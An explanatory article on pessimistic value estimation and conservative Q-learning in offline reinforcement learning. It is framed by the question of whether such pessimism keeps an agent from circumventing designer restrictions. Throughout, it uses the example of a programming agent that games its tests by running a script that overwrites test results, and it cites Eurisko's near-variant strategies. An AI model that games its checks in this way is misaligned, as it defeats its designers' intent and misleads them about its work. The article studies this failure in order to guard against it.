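# Pessimistic value estimation as a brake on novel, untested actions

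## Why a value-maximizing agent is drawn to untested actions

In pessimistic value estimation, an agent values each action at a low but plausible estimate, so that uncertainty counts against the action, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Machine learning researchers use it mainly to stop programs from acting on estimates that are too high by chance, and economists have studied closely related behavior in people. It also matters for AI safety, because getting around a restriction may require an action the agent has rarely or never taken. A pessimistic agent might avoid such an action, even if it would be valuable to the agent and its designers never thought to forbid it.

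### Agents, rewards and Q-values

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns from the consequences of its actions. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation, uses its policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) to choose an action, and then receives a new observation from the environment. At each step the agent also receives a reward, a number that measures how good that action was in that state. The goal is to learn a policy that earns the highest possible total reward on average.

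Since a good action may pay off only later, the agent needs a measure that looks beyond the next reward. The Q-value is the total future reward expected from taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. For action a in state s under policy π,

Q_π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀ is the immediate reward, E averages over everything that might happen next, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy could simply take the highest-valued action in every state. Textbooks call that choice greedy.

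A greedy agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, however small the margin. In one of Murphy's tables, an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time and greedily otherwise picks an action valued at 5.10 over one valued at 4.90 with probability 0.95, the same probability with which it picks 9.00 over 1.00.

People design the reward used in training, called the proxy reward, and it may differ from what they want. For example, a programming agent might earn reward when its code passes a set of tests. Its designers want working code, so they forbid it to edit the tests. But if a build script can overwrite the test results without touching the test files, running the script earns full reward. Getting reward in a way that defeats a restriction the designers meant to hold is called circumvention. The greedy rule does not account for the restriction's purpose, so the agent runs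 the script if its estimated value is even a hundredth higher than that of every other action.

Forbidding the script as well may not help much, because the next-best action may be a close variant of it. An early case involved Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep a minimum share of its tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, one of Eurisko's heuristics led to the idea of using warships as the tenders. This proved useful and prompted a rule change. It was one of several times the program found a strategy close to the one just blocked.

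### How taking the maximum selects errors

A practical agent has only estimates of the true Q-values, and the highest estimate can be too high even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose five actions have the same true value and the errors in their estimates sum to zero. Unless every error is zero, at least one is positive, so the highest estimate is too high. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that for m such actions, with true value V and an average squared error of C, the highest estimate is at least V + √(C/(m − 1)). For five actions and C = 0.04, the overestimate is at least 0.1.

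The overestimate is typically larger than this minimum. If the errors are uniformly random between −1 and 1, the expected overestimate for m actions is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is about 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. An agent that considers more options therefore overestimates its preferred one by more, even though its individual estimates are no worse.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and a similar effect occurs in auctions. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that in the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. The winner of such an auction is likely to have overestimated the lease's value.

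Errors are also largest where data are scarce. The typical error of an average over n independent trials shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so an estimate from one trial is ten times as noisy as an estimate from a hundred. The most extreme estimates therefore tend to come from small samples. *Decision System Engineering* notes that six of Pennsylvania's 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3% of schools, four times as many as expected by chance. Small samples are also overrepresented at the bottom of such rankings, but a maximizer chooses from the top, so it tends to take untested actions it overestimates and miss opportunities it underestimates.

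Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, made this asymmetry exact. They bounded the loss from maximizing an estimate instead of the true value by a sum of two terms. The underestimation term is small if at least one near-best option is not greatly underestimated. The overestimation term is the largest overestimate of any option. Plenty of data about a single good action can make the underestimation term small, but ruling out a large overestimate requires information about every action.

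Their example has 1,000 actions. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and the other 999 each do so with probability 0.01. The data contain 10,000 trials of the good action and one trial of each bad one. At least one bad action almost certainly succeeded on its only trial, so its average is 1, while the good action's average is slightly lower. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will therefore almost always pick a bad one, even if the data include another 10,000 trials of the good one.

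Large problems have too many states and actions for a table of averages, so agents use neural networks that generalize from the cases in the data to the rest. This does not remove the problem. When van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to exact, noise-free values at sampled points, the errors were larger where the samples were further apart. A curve flexible enough to pass through every sample had larger errors between samples than a less flexible one. They also tested DQN, a well-known deep Q-learning system, on Atari games. Its value estimates ended up higher than the returns its policy earned, and in some games they were far higher. In the two most extreme games they show, its scores dropped when the overestimation began.

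Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to select the action and another to evaluate it. This brought the estimates closer to the true values and raised scores on several games, though *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as partial. Double DQN aims for an unbiased estimate of the selected action's value, whereas a pessimistic method would deliberately lower the estimate when it is based on little data.

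An agent that can try an overrated action will often see a poor result and lower its estimate. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this correction disappears in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded experience without trying new actions. If the policy can produce out-of-distribution actions (ones unlike the data that trained the estimate) and their values are wrongly high, it will learn to produce them. The errors also spread, because Q-learning builds each estimate partly from its estimates for the next step. In an experiment reproduced in the paper, an agent learned to control a simulated running robot from recorded data. Its actual return rose at first, then fell sharply as training continued, and adding data did not generally prevent the fall.

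Learning by trial is a weak safeguard against circumvention, because the trial is itself the act that the designers wanted to prevent. Worse, the trial may succeed, as when the programming agent overwrites its test results and receives the reward. Its high estimate of the proxy reward was then correct. Pessimism is designed to catch wrong estimates, so it can stop a bypass that will earn reward only while the agent lacks the data to be sure that it will.

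### A worked example

The simplest pessimistic rule scores each action by its average reward minus a penalty that shrinks as trials accumulate. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyse a rule of this kind, which uses a lower confidence bound: an estimate minus a penalty that grows with its uncertainty. For illustration, let the score be

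mean − λ/√n, with λ = 0.5

where n is the number of trials and λ is the weight of the penalty. The programming agent can fix the bug, which is permitted, or run the script that overwrites the results.

| Action | Trials | Mean reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted fix | 100 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Bypass, tried once | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Bypass, after 400 successful trials | 400 | 0.80 | 0.025 | 0.775 |

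A greedy agent without the penalty compares 0.80 with 0.70 and takes the bypass, while the pessimistic agent compares 0.30 with 0.65 and refuses it. After 400 trials of the bypass that average 0.80, the pessimistic agent compares 0.775 with 0.65 and takes it, though the switch comes much earlier, at the twelfth trial. Even if unlimited data on the permitted fix raised its score to the full 0.70, the bypass would overtake it at trial 26.

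Only the amount of data about the bypass changed between the second row and the third. The penalty depends on how unfamiliar an action is, regardless of whether it is harmful. A harmless new debugging technique with one trial and an estimate of 0.80 would also score 0.30, so the agent would refuse it too.

On its own, this agent would never collect the other 399 trials, because it refuses the bypass every time. The data would have to come from random exploration, an earlier version of the agent, or records of other agents or people doing the same thing.

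The weight of 0.5 is lenient. Rashidinejad and colleagues derive their penalty from a standard inequality for rewards between 0 and 1. With two actions and an allowed failure probability of 10%, it is about 1.36/√n, which delays the switch from trial 12 to trial 34 but doesn't otherwise change the result. It matters more that the penalty differs between actions, because subtracting the same large constant from every estimate leaves their ranking unchanged, as Buckman and colleagues point out.

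The rule is also not always a good way to earn reward. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) studies a choice among boxes with hidden rewards, given a noisy estimate of each reward and the size of the noise in each estimate. It proves that choosing the box with the highest estimate minus a fixed multiple of the noise can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible policy, and so can choosing the box with the highest raw estimate.

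### Pessimism is not risk aversion

Risk aversion is a dislike of variable outcomes whose odds the agent knows, whereas pessimism is a response to odds it does not know. Murphy draws a matching distinction when discussing exploration in reinforcement learning, between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce, and irreducible uncertainty, which remains however much the agent learns.

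Risk aversion and pessimism can lead to opposite choices. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.70, and another gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.80. A risk-averse agent that values a reward at its square root rates the certain reward at about 0.84 and the gamble at 0.80, so it declines the gamble no matter how much experience it has. After 10,000 trials of each action, the pessimistic agent's penalty on either one is only 0.005, so it takes the gamble. Pessimism is much closer to what economists call ambiguity aversion, a preference for known over unknown probabilities.

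This matters for restrictions because bypassing one can have a predictable result. The script that overwrites test results may work every time, and risk aversion would not stop an agent with good data on the script from running it.

### What the brake depends on

Pessimism holds an agent back from circumvention only if circumvention is unfamiliar to the agent, the agent registers that unfamiliarity as uncertainty, and it continues to penalize uncertainty.

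The worked example loses its protection as soon as the bypass becomes familiar, and a dozen trials are enough for that.

An agent that counts trials can easily tell when an action is unfamiliar. A neural network keeps no such count, so it may treat the forbidden script like the build scripts it has run a hundred times. The penalty would then be 0.05, and the agent would choose the untried bypass, which would score 0.75 against 0.65 for the alternative. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe something similar in ordinary Q-learning, whose inflated values they call "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty".

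The penalty is a design choice, and there are good reasons to choose differently. Designers who want an agent to discover things often add an exploration bonus, which Murphy describes as a reward that is large for actions the agent has rarely tried in a given state. If 0.5/√n is added as a bonus instead of subtracted as a penalty, the once-tried bypass scores 1.30 and the permitted fix scores 0.75. Later training could also change the penalty's weight, and so could the agent, if it has any say in how it makes decisions.

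## How conservative Q-learning marks down actions missing from the data

The lower confidence bound in the worked example penalized each action when the agent was choosing. That is enough when an action earns all its reward at once. In a task with several steps, an error in the value of one untried action can spread to the values of actions the agent has taken many times, and a penalty based only on those actions' own trial counts will not correct it.

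### How an error spreads without a correction

Q-learning values an action by adding the reward it earned to the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If the records contain a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the target for that step is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum covers every action a′ that the agent could take in s′, whether or not anyone has tried it.

Suppose the records show the programming agent opening the build directory a thousand times and always making the permitted fix next, for a reward of 0.70. The agent has never run the script that overwrites the test results, and the network by chance values that action at 2.00. Rewards in this task never exceed 1, but the data contain no example that would correct this estimate. With γ = 0.99, the target for opening the build directory becomes 1.98 instead of 0.69, and the target for the step before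 it becomes 1.96. Both values are nearly three times what they should be, even though the agent has plenty of data on both steps.

An offline agent cannot run the script to find out that it is worth less, but it cannot ignore untried behavior either. Levine and colleagues point out that an offline method has to estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, because a policy that only repeats the recorded behavior cannot improve on it.

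During training, these errors come from unfamiliar actions, not unfamiliar states, because every target uses a state in the records. After deployment, the policy may also reach new states. Levine and colleagues illustrate the danger with a policy that imitates correct actions with a small error rate. Its total number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more.

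### The loss, term by term

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the pessimism into the training of the Q-values, so that low values spread back through the targets just as errors do. Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), looks for the Q-values that minimize

½ E_data[(Q(s, a) − y(s, a))²] + α E_μ[Q(s, a)] − α E_data[Q(s, a)]

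The squared term is the ordinary fitting error. E_data averages over the recorded states and actions, and y(s, a) is the target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the policy that the agent is evaluating. With α = 0, only the squared term remains, and the agent has no protection against the script valued at 2.00.

The term α E_μ[Q(s, a)] pushes down the values of actions drawn from μ, a distribution the designer chooses, in the recorded states. The term −α E_data[Q(s, a)] pushes up the values of the recorded actions. Without this second term, every action that could be drawn from μ would lose value, including those most common in the data.

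A table of values, with one entry for each state and action, shows what the three terms do together. Let π_data be the share of the records at a given state that contain a given action. The part of the loss that involves that action's value Q is

½ π_data (Q − y)² + α (μ − π_data) Q

Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives

π_data (Q − y) + α (μ − π_data) = 0

and therefore

Q = y − α (μ/π_data − 1)

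Conservative Q-learning lowers an action's value below its target if μ draws the action more often than it appears in the data, raises it above the target if μ draws it less often, and leaves it at the target if the two frequencies are equal.

To evaluate a fixed policy, Kumar and colleagues set μ equal to that policy. To learn a new one, they choose the μ that maximizes the push-down term plus an entropy bonus. This μ selects each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), and the push-down term becomes α log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth version of the maximum. The term therefore pushes down hardest on the actions with the highest current values, the ones a greedy agent would pick.

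### A bypass in one percent of the records

Take the programming agent again, with a target of 0.80 for the bypass and 0.70 for the permitted fix. Let α = 0.05, and let the policy under evaluation use the bypass half of the time. If 1% of the records contain the bypass, its value falls by

0.05 × (0.50/0.01 − 1) = 2.45

while the value of the permitted fix rises by 0.05 × (1 − 0.50/0.99), or about 0.025. The table repeats the calculation for larger shares.

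| Bypass's share of the records | Value of the bypass | Value of the permitted fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.65 | 0.725 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.722 |
| 30% | 0.767 | 0.714 |

The bypass overtakes the fix once it makes up about a fifth of the records.

The formula does not include the number of records, so a bypass that occurs 100 times in 10,000 records loses 2.45, as does one that occurs 100,000 times in 10 million. The penalty of 0.5/√n from the earlier example would shrink from 0.05 to 0.0016 between those two cases. CQL with a fixed α can therefore keep avoiding a bypass that is rare but well documented, while a penalty based on trial counts would not. It can also keep avoiding a rare improvement that is harmless.

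When μ is proportional to exp(Q), the downward pressure on the bypass also eases as its value falls, because μ draws it less often. In the 1% case, the values settle at about −0.39 for the bypass and 0.71 for the fix, and μ still draws the bypass a quarter of the time.

If the records do not contain the bypass, the formula divides by zero. In a table, no fitting error would then limit the drop, so the bypass's value would keep falling until it reached whatever minimum the designer had set. In a neural network, raising the values of ordinary build scripts may also raise the value of a forbidden script that resembles them.

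### What the lower bound covers

The main guarantee concerns the policy's value, meaning the average of the Q-values over the actions the policy would take. When μ equals the policy π, the average reduction at a state is

α Σ π (π/π_data − 1) = α Σ (π − π_data)²/π_data

with the sums running over actions. It cannot be negative, and in the 1% case it is 1.21. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

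estimated value of π ≤ true value of π − αP + N

where P adds up the squared differences above over the states the policy goes on to visit, and N does the same for the error from having a finite number of records. If α is large enough for αP to exceed N, the estimate is a lower bound.

The bound does not hold for each action separately. In the table above, the permitted fix is slightly overvalued in every row. Dropping the push-up term would give a lower bound for every action, but the bypass's estimated value would fall by 2.50 instead of 2.45, and the fix's would fall by 0.025 instead of rising by 0.025.

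The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that values are stored in a table, and that every action has a non-zero probability in the records at each recorded state. The last assumption excludes the untried bypass. The required α shrinks as records accumulate, but it grows without limit as the policy approaches the recorded behavior, because P then goes to zero. If the policy changes during training, it must change slowly. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear functions and some neural networks, but leave deep networks in general as an open problem.

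In practice designers rarely work out the required α. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, they usually fix it somewhere between 1 and 10 or let the program adjust it to control the gap between values inside and outside the data. Neither choice checks the condition in the theorem. (The worked example's 0.05 looks small beside those figures, but α is in units of reward, so a sensible size depends on how large the rewards are.)

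Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, give the first analysis of how many records CQL needs when it estimates values with something other than a table. They also prove that even if the learner has only four candidate value functions, one of them correct, and the records cover the best policy well, the number of records it needs can grow with the square root of the number of states. The learner can know the possible values almost exactly and still not know which first action leads to the better ones. A clear gap in value between the best action and the next best is one condition that helps.

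The bound held in the experiments Kumar and colleagues ran to check it. On three datasets from a simulated hopping robot, CQL's estimates were 7 to 43 points below its policies' actual returns. Without the push-up term, they were 23 to 157 points below. Taking the lowest estimate from 20 separate Q-networks, a common precaution, still gave values 2,470 to 885,000 points too high.

### The results of 2020

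Kumar and colleagues tested CQL mainly on D4RL, a collection of recorded behavior from simulated robots. Scores were scaled so that random behavior was near 0 and an expert near 100. They compared CQL with several methods, including BEAR and BRAC, which keep the learned policy close to the recorded behavior; SAC, a standard algorithm with no offline correction; and behavioral cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. Each score was the average of four training runs.

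On data from a single policy, CQL did about as well as the best competitor. With middling-quality data from a simulated running robot, it scored 44.4, against 45.5 for one version of BRAC. Its large gains came from data that mixed good and bad behavior. On data combining a middling walking policy with an expert one, CQL scored 98.7 and the best competitor 11.3. In the four larger versions of a maze task, CQL scored between 14.9 and 61.2, while every competitor scored zero except BEAR, which reached 8.0 in one maze. The choice of μ mattered a great deal in those mazes, where a variant of CQL with a different μ scored only 2.3 to 5.1.

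CQL did not get the highest score on every task. On a pen-handling task for a robotic hand, with data partly from an imitation policy, plain imitation scored 56.9, while the two CQL variants scored about 40.

"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" also reports tests of CQL on five Atari games, using small fractions of another agent's recorded play. With 1% of the records, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, while the better of two deep Q-learning methods without its penalty scored 384. With 10%, the scores were 13,856 and 8,624, and CQL fell behind on two of the other games. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that guards against errors caused by sparse data.

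### Other ways to build in the same caution

The most direct alternative keeps the policy near the recorded actions. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to a standard algorithm, which penalizes the policy for departing from those actions. ReBRAC applies such a penalty to both the policy and the value estimates. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating unrecorded actions by learning only from recorded steps, giving extra weight to those that turned out better than expected. It then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those it estimates to be better.

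Restricting only the policy leaves errors in the Q-values. Kumar and colleagues trained BEAR on expert data and found that its network assigned a higher value to the best of a sample of random actions than to the recorded ones. The difference grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse. CQL's network generally assigned higher values to the recorded actions.

Another approach is to train an ensemble of Q-networks on the same records and use the lowest of their estimates. The estimates tend to be similar for common actions, where the data constrain them, and to differ elsewhere. If the networks' errors were independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lowest of two estimates would on average be 0.56σ below the mean, and the lowest of ten would be 1.54σ below it. The minimum works like a lower confidence bound whose penalty grows with the number of networks.

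Real networks do not make independent errors, which may explain why even 20 of them gave such high estimates in the hopping-robot test. SAC-N, the plain version of this method, sometimes uses as many as 200. EDAC needs fewer because it penalizes networks for responding in the same way to small changes in the action. Neither method helps if all the networks make the same mistake about a bypass.

**Penalizing uncertain dynamics.** Some agents learn to predict what each action will do and then practice in simulation. MOPO trains several such models and replaces the predicted reward r with

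r − λu

where u measures how much the models disagree about the outcome. MOReL ends a simulated run when the disagreement passes a threshold. COMBO combines simulation with CQL, pushing down the values of simulated actions that probably lie outside the records. Unlike CQL, which trains only on recorded states, these methods can mark down the unfamiliar states to which a bypass might lead. But a script that overwrites a file has an easily predicted effect, and if the models agree on it, MOPO charges almost nothing.

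### Where CQL stands in 2025 and 2026

CQL is now a standard baseline, and newer methods usually beat it. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, list average scores on 12 D4RL movement datasets: 61.6 for CQL, 70.3 for MOPO, 76.0 for EDAC and 83.6 for VIPO, the best method. Their own agent scores 80.1 without deliberate pessimism, by training for good average performance over many plausible models. It does much worse in the maze tasks, scoring 28.8 against 64.9 for the best pessimistic model-based method.

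*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) warns that published scores are hard to compare because research teams often tune their methods with an unreported number of trials in the test environment. It reimplements ten methods and measures how well each does with a limited number of such trials. ReBRAC and IQL did best overall, though neither did well on every dataset. Outside the movement tasks, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth and failed to beat imitation. The paper also combines earlier methods into a single program but leaves out CQL, explaining that "its substandard performance does not justify its complexity".

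Their scores for CQL differ widely from the original ones.

| Dataset | CQL in 2020 | CQL in the 2025 re-run | Imitation in the 2025 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 104.8 | 3.3 | 93.0 |
| Hopper, expert | 109.9 | 1.4 | 109.5 |
| Walker2d, expert | 153.9 | 2.4 | 108.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 44.4 | 63.9 | 42.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 58.0 | 7.6 | 55.7 |
| Walker2d, medium | 79.2 | 87.9 | 63.8 |

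Some of the difference may come from the data. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the 2020 scores used an early release of the datasets, so it takes its CQL movement scores from a later paper. The change in datasets is unlikely to explain the expert rows. Expert recordings ought to be the easiest case for a method that favors recorded actions, and imitation did well on them. EDAC also collapsed on two of the three expert datasets, while TD3+BC, ReBRAC and IQL all scored above 95 on every one. At least in this re-run, restricting actions directly was more reliable on narrow data than lowering values and relying on the policy to adjust.

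Old scores also reappear in later papers. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a results table with eight CQL scores on movement tasks, five of which are identical to the 2020 scores. The caption describes averages over five training runs, but the 2020 scores used four.

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares CQL, IQL and TD3+BC at their default settings on tasks that require an agent to adapt from a few examples. CQL generally performed about as well as IQL and was clearly better in two environments, while TD3+BC usually performed worse than both.

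*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) compares CQL with two action-restricting methods, TD3+BC and BCQ, on warehouse data. By a separate estimate of long-term value, CQL improved on the existing policy by 23%, compared with about 10% for the others. But CQL's immediate reward was 114% lower than the existing policy's on average, and its five training runs ranged from 226% lower to 17% higher. The other two methods stayed within 3% of the existing policy on average. CQL may have given up early reward to earn more later, but the long-term estimate is a learned Q-value and may be too high.

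## What lower bounds on value guarantee, and what they do when the reward is wrong

An agent that never overestimates value may still choose badly. The bound for conservative Q-learning keeps the agent from overestimating the value of its own policy, but in a task without negative rewards, an agent that valued everything at zero would also satisfy the bound. Designers also need to know how much reward the agent gives up by following low estimates. Theorists have worked this out for simpler methods, which subtract an explicit penalty at every step.

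### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyze a method of this kind called pessimistic value iteration. It handles tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards between 0 and 1, and it works backwards from the last step. For each action in each state, the algorithm averages the recorded reward plus the value it has already computed for the state that came next. Then it subtracts a penalty. If a table can hold every state and action, the score is essentially

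Q̂(s, a) = average of [r + V̂(s′)] − λ/√n

where n is the number of times the records contain action a in state s at that step. The algorithm raises negative scores to zero and caps each score at the number of steps left, since no policy could earn more. The highest score in a state becomes V̂(s), which feeds into the step before.

The lower confidence bound in the first worked example did the same for a single choice. Here the penalties add up across steps, so uncertainty about a late step also lowers the values of the steps that lead to it. The programming agent's records show it opening the build directory a thousand times and always making the permitted fix next. With λ = 0.5, the fix scores 0.70 − 0.016 = 0.684. The script that overwrites the test results has no records, so it scores zero. Opening the directory therefore scores 0.684 − 0.016 = 0.668, whereas uncorrected Q-learning gave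 it 1.98.

For problems too large for a table, Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features. They subtract a larger penalty from an action's estimated value when its combination of features is poorly represented in the records.

### Why a valid lower bound limits the loss

Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π, and let L(π) be a lower bound that holds for every policy. The agent chooses π̂, the policy with the highest lower bound, although the best policy is π*. Then

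L(π̂) ≤ V(π̂), because the bound is valid

L(π*) ≤ L(π̂), because π̂ has the highest bound

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π*), by combining the two

The agent loses at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its pessimistic value. The argument assumes nothing about the problem's structure. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give a version of it in a footnote to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and call it folklore because they could not find an earlier paper that stated it.

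If each penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimate, the lower bound is below the true value by at most twice the penalty, because the estimate may already be too low by the size of the penalty before the agent subtracts it. For pessimistic value iteration, Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the expected sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. This holds whenever every penalty is at least as large as the corresponding estimation error, which a suitable λ ensures with high probability.

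A greedy agent has no such guarantee, because its loss also depends on how much it overestimates the action it picks. Jin and colleagues call this part of the loss spurious correlation, since the agent's choice and the error in its estimate come from the same data. A valid penalty removes this part but leaves the uncertainty about the best policy itself, which they prove no algorithm can remove in general.

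### One good policy is enough

The bound must be valid for every policy, but it needs to be tight only for the best one. In the thousand-action example by Buckman and colleagues, the data contain 10,000 trials of the good action and one of each bad action. The inequality that gave a penalty of 1.36/√n for two actions gives about 2.23/√n for a thousand. The good action's penalty is then 0.022, so the agent's loss is at most 0.045. The 999 poorly tested actions raise this limit only through the slightly larger λ needed to cover them all.

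Theorists call this requirement single-policy coverage. Earlier analyses typically assumed that the data covered all states and actions, or every policy the agent might consider, which real records rarely do. Jin and colleagues assume only good coverage of the best policy's path, and the agent does not have to know which path that is. If that coverage grows in proportion to the number of recorded episodes, the bound halves each time the number of episodes quadruples. The agent can also do much better than whoever produced the records, because the bound does not depend on how many poor episodes they contain.

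The derivation also works with any other policy in place of π*, so if the data don't cover the best policy, the agent still does nearly as well as the best policy that is well covered. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for a more conservative Q-learning update. In certain settings, this update finds approximately the best policy within the states and actions that the data cover.

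Jin and colleagues allow whoever collects the data to choose actions in any way, even adversarially, but they assume that the recorded rewards and transitions come from the task the agent will face.

### When greedy and optimistic rules do as well

Xiao and colleagues question whether such theorems favor pessimism at all. They study a single choice among k actions, each with a fixed number of recorded trials, and compare rules that pick the action with the highest

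mean − λ/√n

A positive λ gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a negative λ gives an optimistic rule that favors poorly tested actions. Up to a logarithmic factor, all of these rules provably have the smallest worst-case loss any rule could achieve, provided λ is not too far from zero.

This is because the least-tested action determines the worst case. A pessimistic rule misses that action when it is the best one, and an optimistic rule takes it when it is bad. The loss from either mistake can be about as large as the uncertainty in the action's value. The pessimistic rule does badly when the counts in the thousand-action example are reversed. With one trial of the good action and 10,000 of each bad one, it picks a bad action and loses 0.98. The greedy rule finds the good action whenever its only trial succeeds, which happens 99% of the time.

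The rules therefore do well on different problems. The pessimistic rule needs plenty of data about at least one good action, while the optimistic rule needs plenty of data about every action worse than some good one, so that it can rule them out. The greedy rule's guarantee requires both. In simulations with 100 actions, the pessimistic rule did best when the data came mostly from the best or tenth-best action, and the optimistic rule did best when the data largely omitted the best actions.

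Pessimism's requirement is usually easier to meet. Suppose that a random half of ten actions has unlimited data and each of the others has been tried once. Xiao and colleagues show that the pessimistic rule then has a lower upper bound on loss than the optimistic rule in at least 251 cases out of 252. In their simulations, the share of random problems on which pessimism did best quickly approached 100% as the number of actions grew. With only two actions, pessimism and optimism each did best half the time.

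They also prove that no rule is close to the best possible on every problem. To compare the rules, they divide each rule's loss by how hard it would be to estimate the best action's value if you already knew which action was best. By this measure the pessimistic rule is within a logarithmic factor of optimal, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. A large loss therefore counts for less when the best action has been poorly tested than when it has been well tested.

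This is compatible with the result of Jin and colleagues, who also claim that pessimism is optimal. Their lower bound compares the loss with the uncertainty along the best policy's path, so it likewise allows for problems where the data cover that path poorly.

A pessimistic agent misses the highest-reward action when that action is almost untested. Judged by the reward alone, this is a failure. But if the action is a bypass, the designers would be pleased that the agent missed it, so this weakness can be an advantage against circumvention.

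### Training on the wrong reward

All of these guarantees concern the recorded reward, so they can work against the designers if it is a proxy that rewards circumvention. Suppose a bypass earns a proxy reward of 0.80 and the permitted fix earns 0.70. With a penalty of 1.36/√n, about 740 trials of the bypass are enough to guarantee a loss below 0.10. Choosing the permitted fix would lose exactly 0.10 in proxy reward, so the theorem in effect guarantees that the agent will use the bypass.

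In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence on what pessimism does when a bypass is missing from the data. They kept the recorded states and actions of standard datasets but replaced the rewards with zero everywhere, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true reward multiplied by −1. They then trained ordinary offline algorithms on the altered data and scored the resulting policies by the true reward.

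The experiments involved about 16,000 agents trained on 15 D4RL movement datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Two of the five algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic and train the policy against deliberately low value estimates that are consistent with the data. The other three are CQL, IQL and the decision transformer. The decision transformer learns to predict the actions that accompany a given total reward and has no explicit pessimism.

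One task used the simulated hopping robot, which earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. An episode ends early if the robot falls. The table shows ATAC's average scores over ten training runs, on the same D4RL scale as before.

| Source of hopper data | Imitation | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
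| Middling policy | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Many policies | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Middling and expert | 53.6 | 104.2 | 98.9 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 111.4 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |

On data from a middling policy, ATAC scored higher with each of the three wrong rewards than with the true one, and far higher than imitation did. With each wrong reward, the robot hopped for almost the full 1,000 steps, compared with an average of 457 in the data. None of the wrong rewards gave it an incentive to stay upright, and the negated reward penalized it for moving forward and for every step it survived.

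A fair comparison requires the column with falls removed. Li and colleagues deleted the recorded falls from the wrong-reward data because falling would otherwise have counted as familiar behavior. On the random policy's data, this deletion alone raised ATAC's true-reward score from 5.6 to 18.8, which accounts for much of the apparent benefit of the wrong rewards.

On the hopper data from many policies, CQL's score fell from 79.7 with the true reward to between 1.9 and 7.6 with the wrong ones. The wrong rewards were probably not the main cause of this drop, because CQL scored only 4.4 with the true reward once the falls were gone. Li and colleagues suggest that CQL's training becomes unstable without a signal that marks the end of an episode.

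For each algorithm with adjustable pessimism, the experimenters also tried up to four settings and kept the one that scored best under the true reward. They repeated this for every combination of dataset and training reward. On the medium-quality hopper data, the coefficient they chose for ATAC ranged from 1 to 100 depending on the training reward. Designers who had only the wrong reward could not have tuned the pessimism this way, so the results show what a well-chosen degree of pessimism can achieve.

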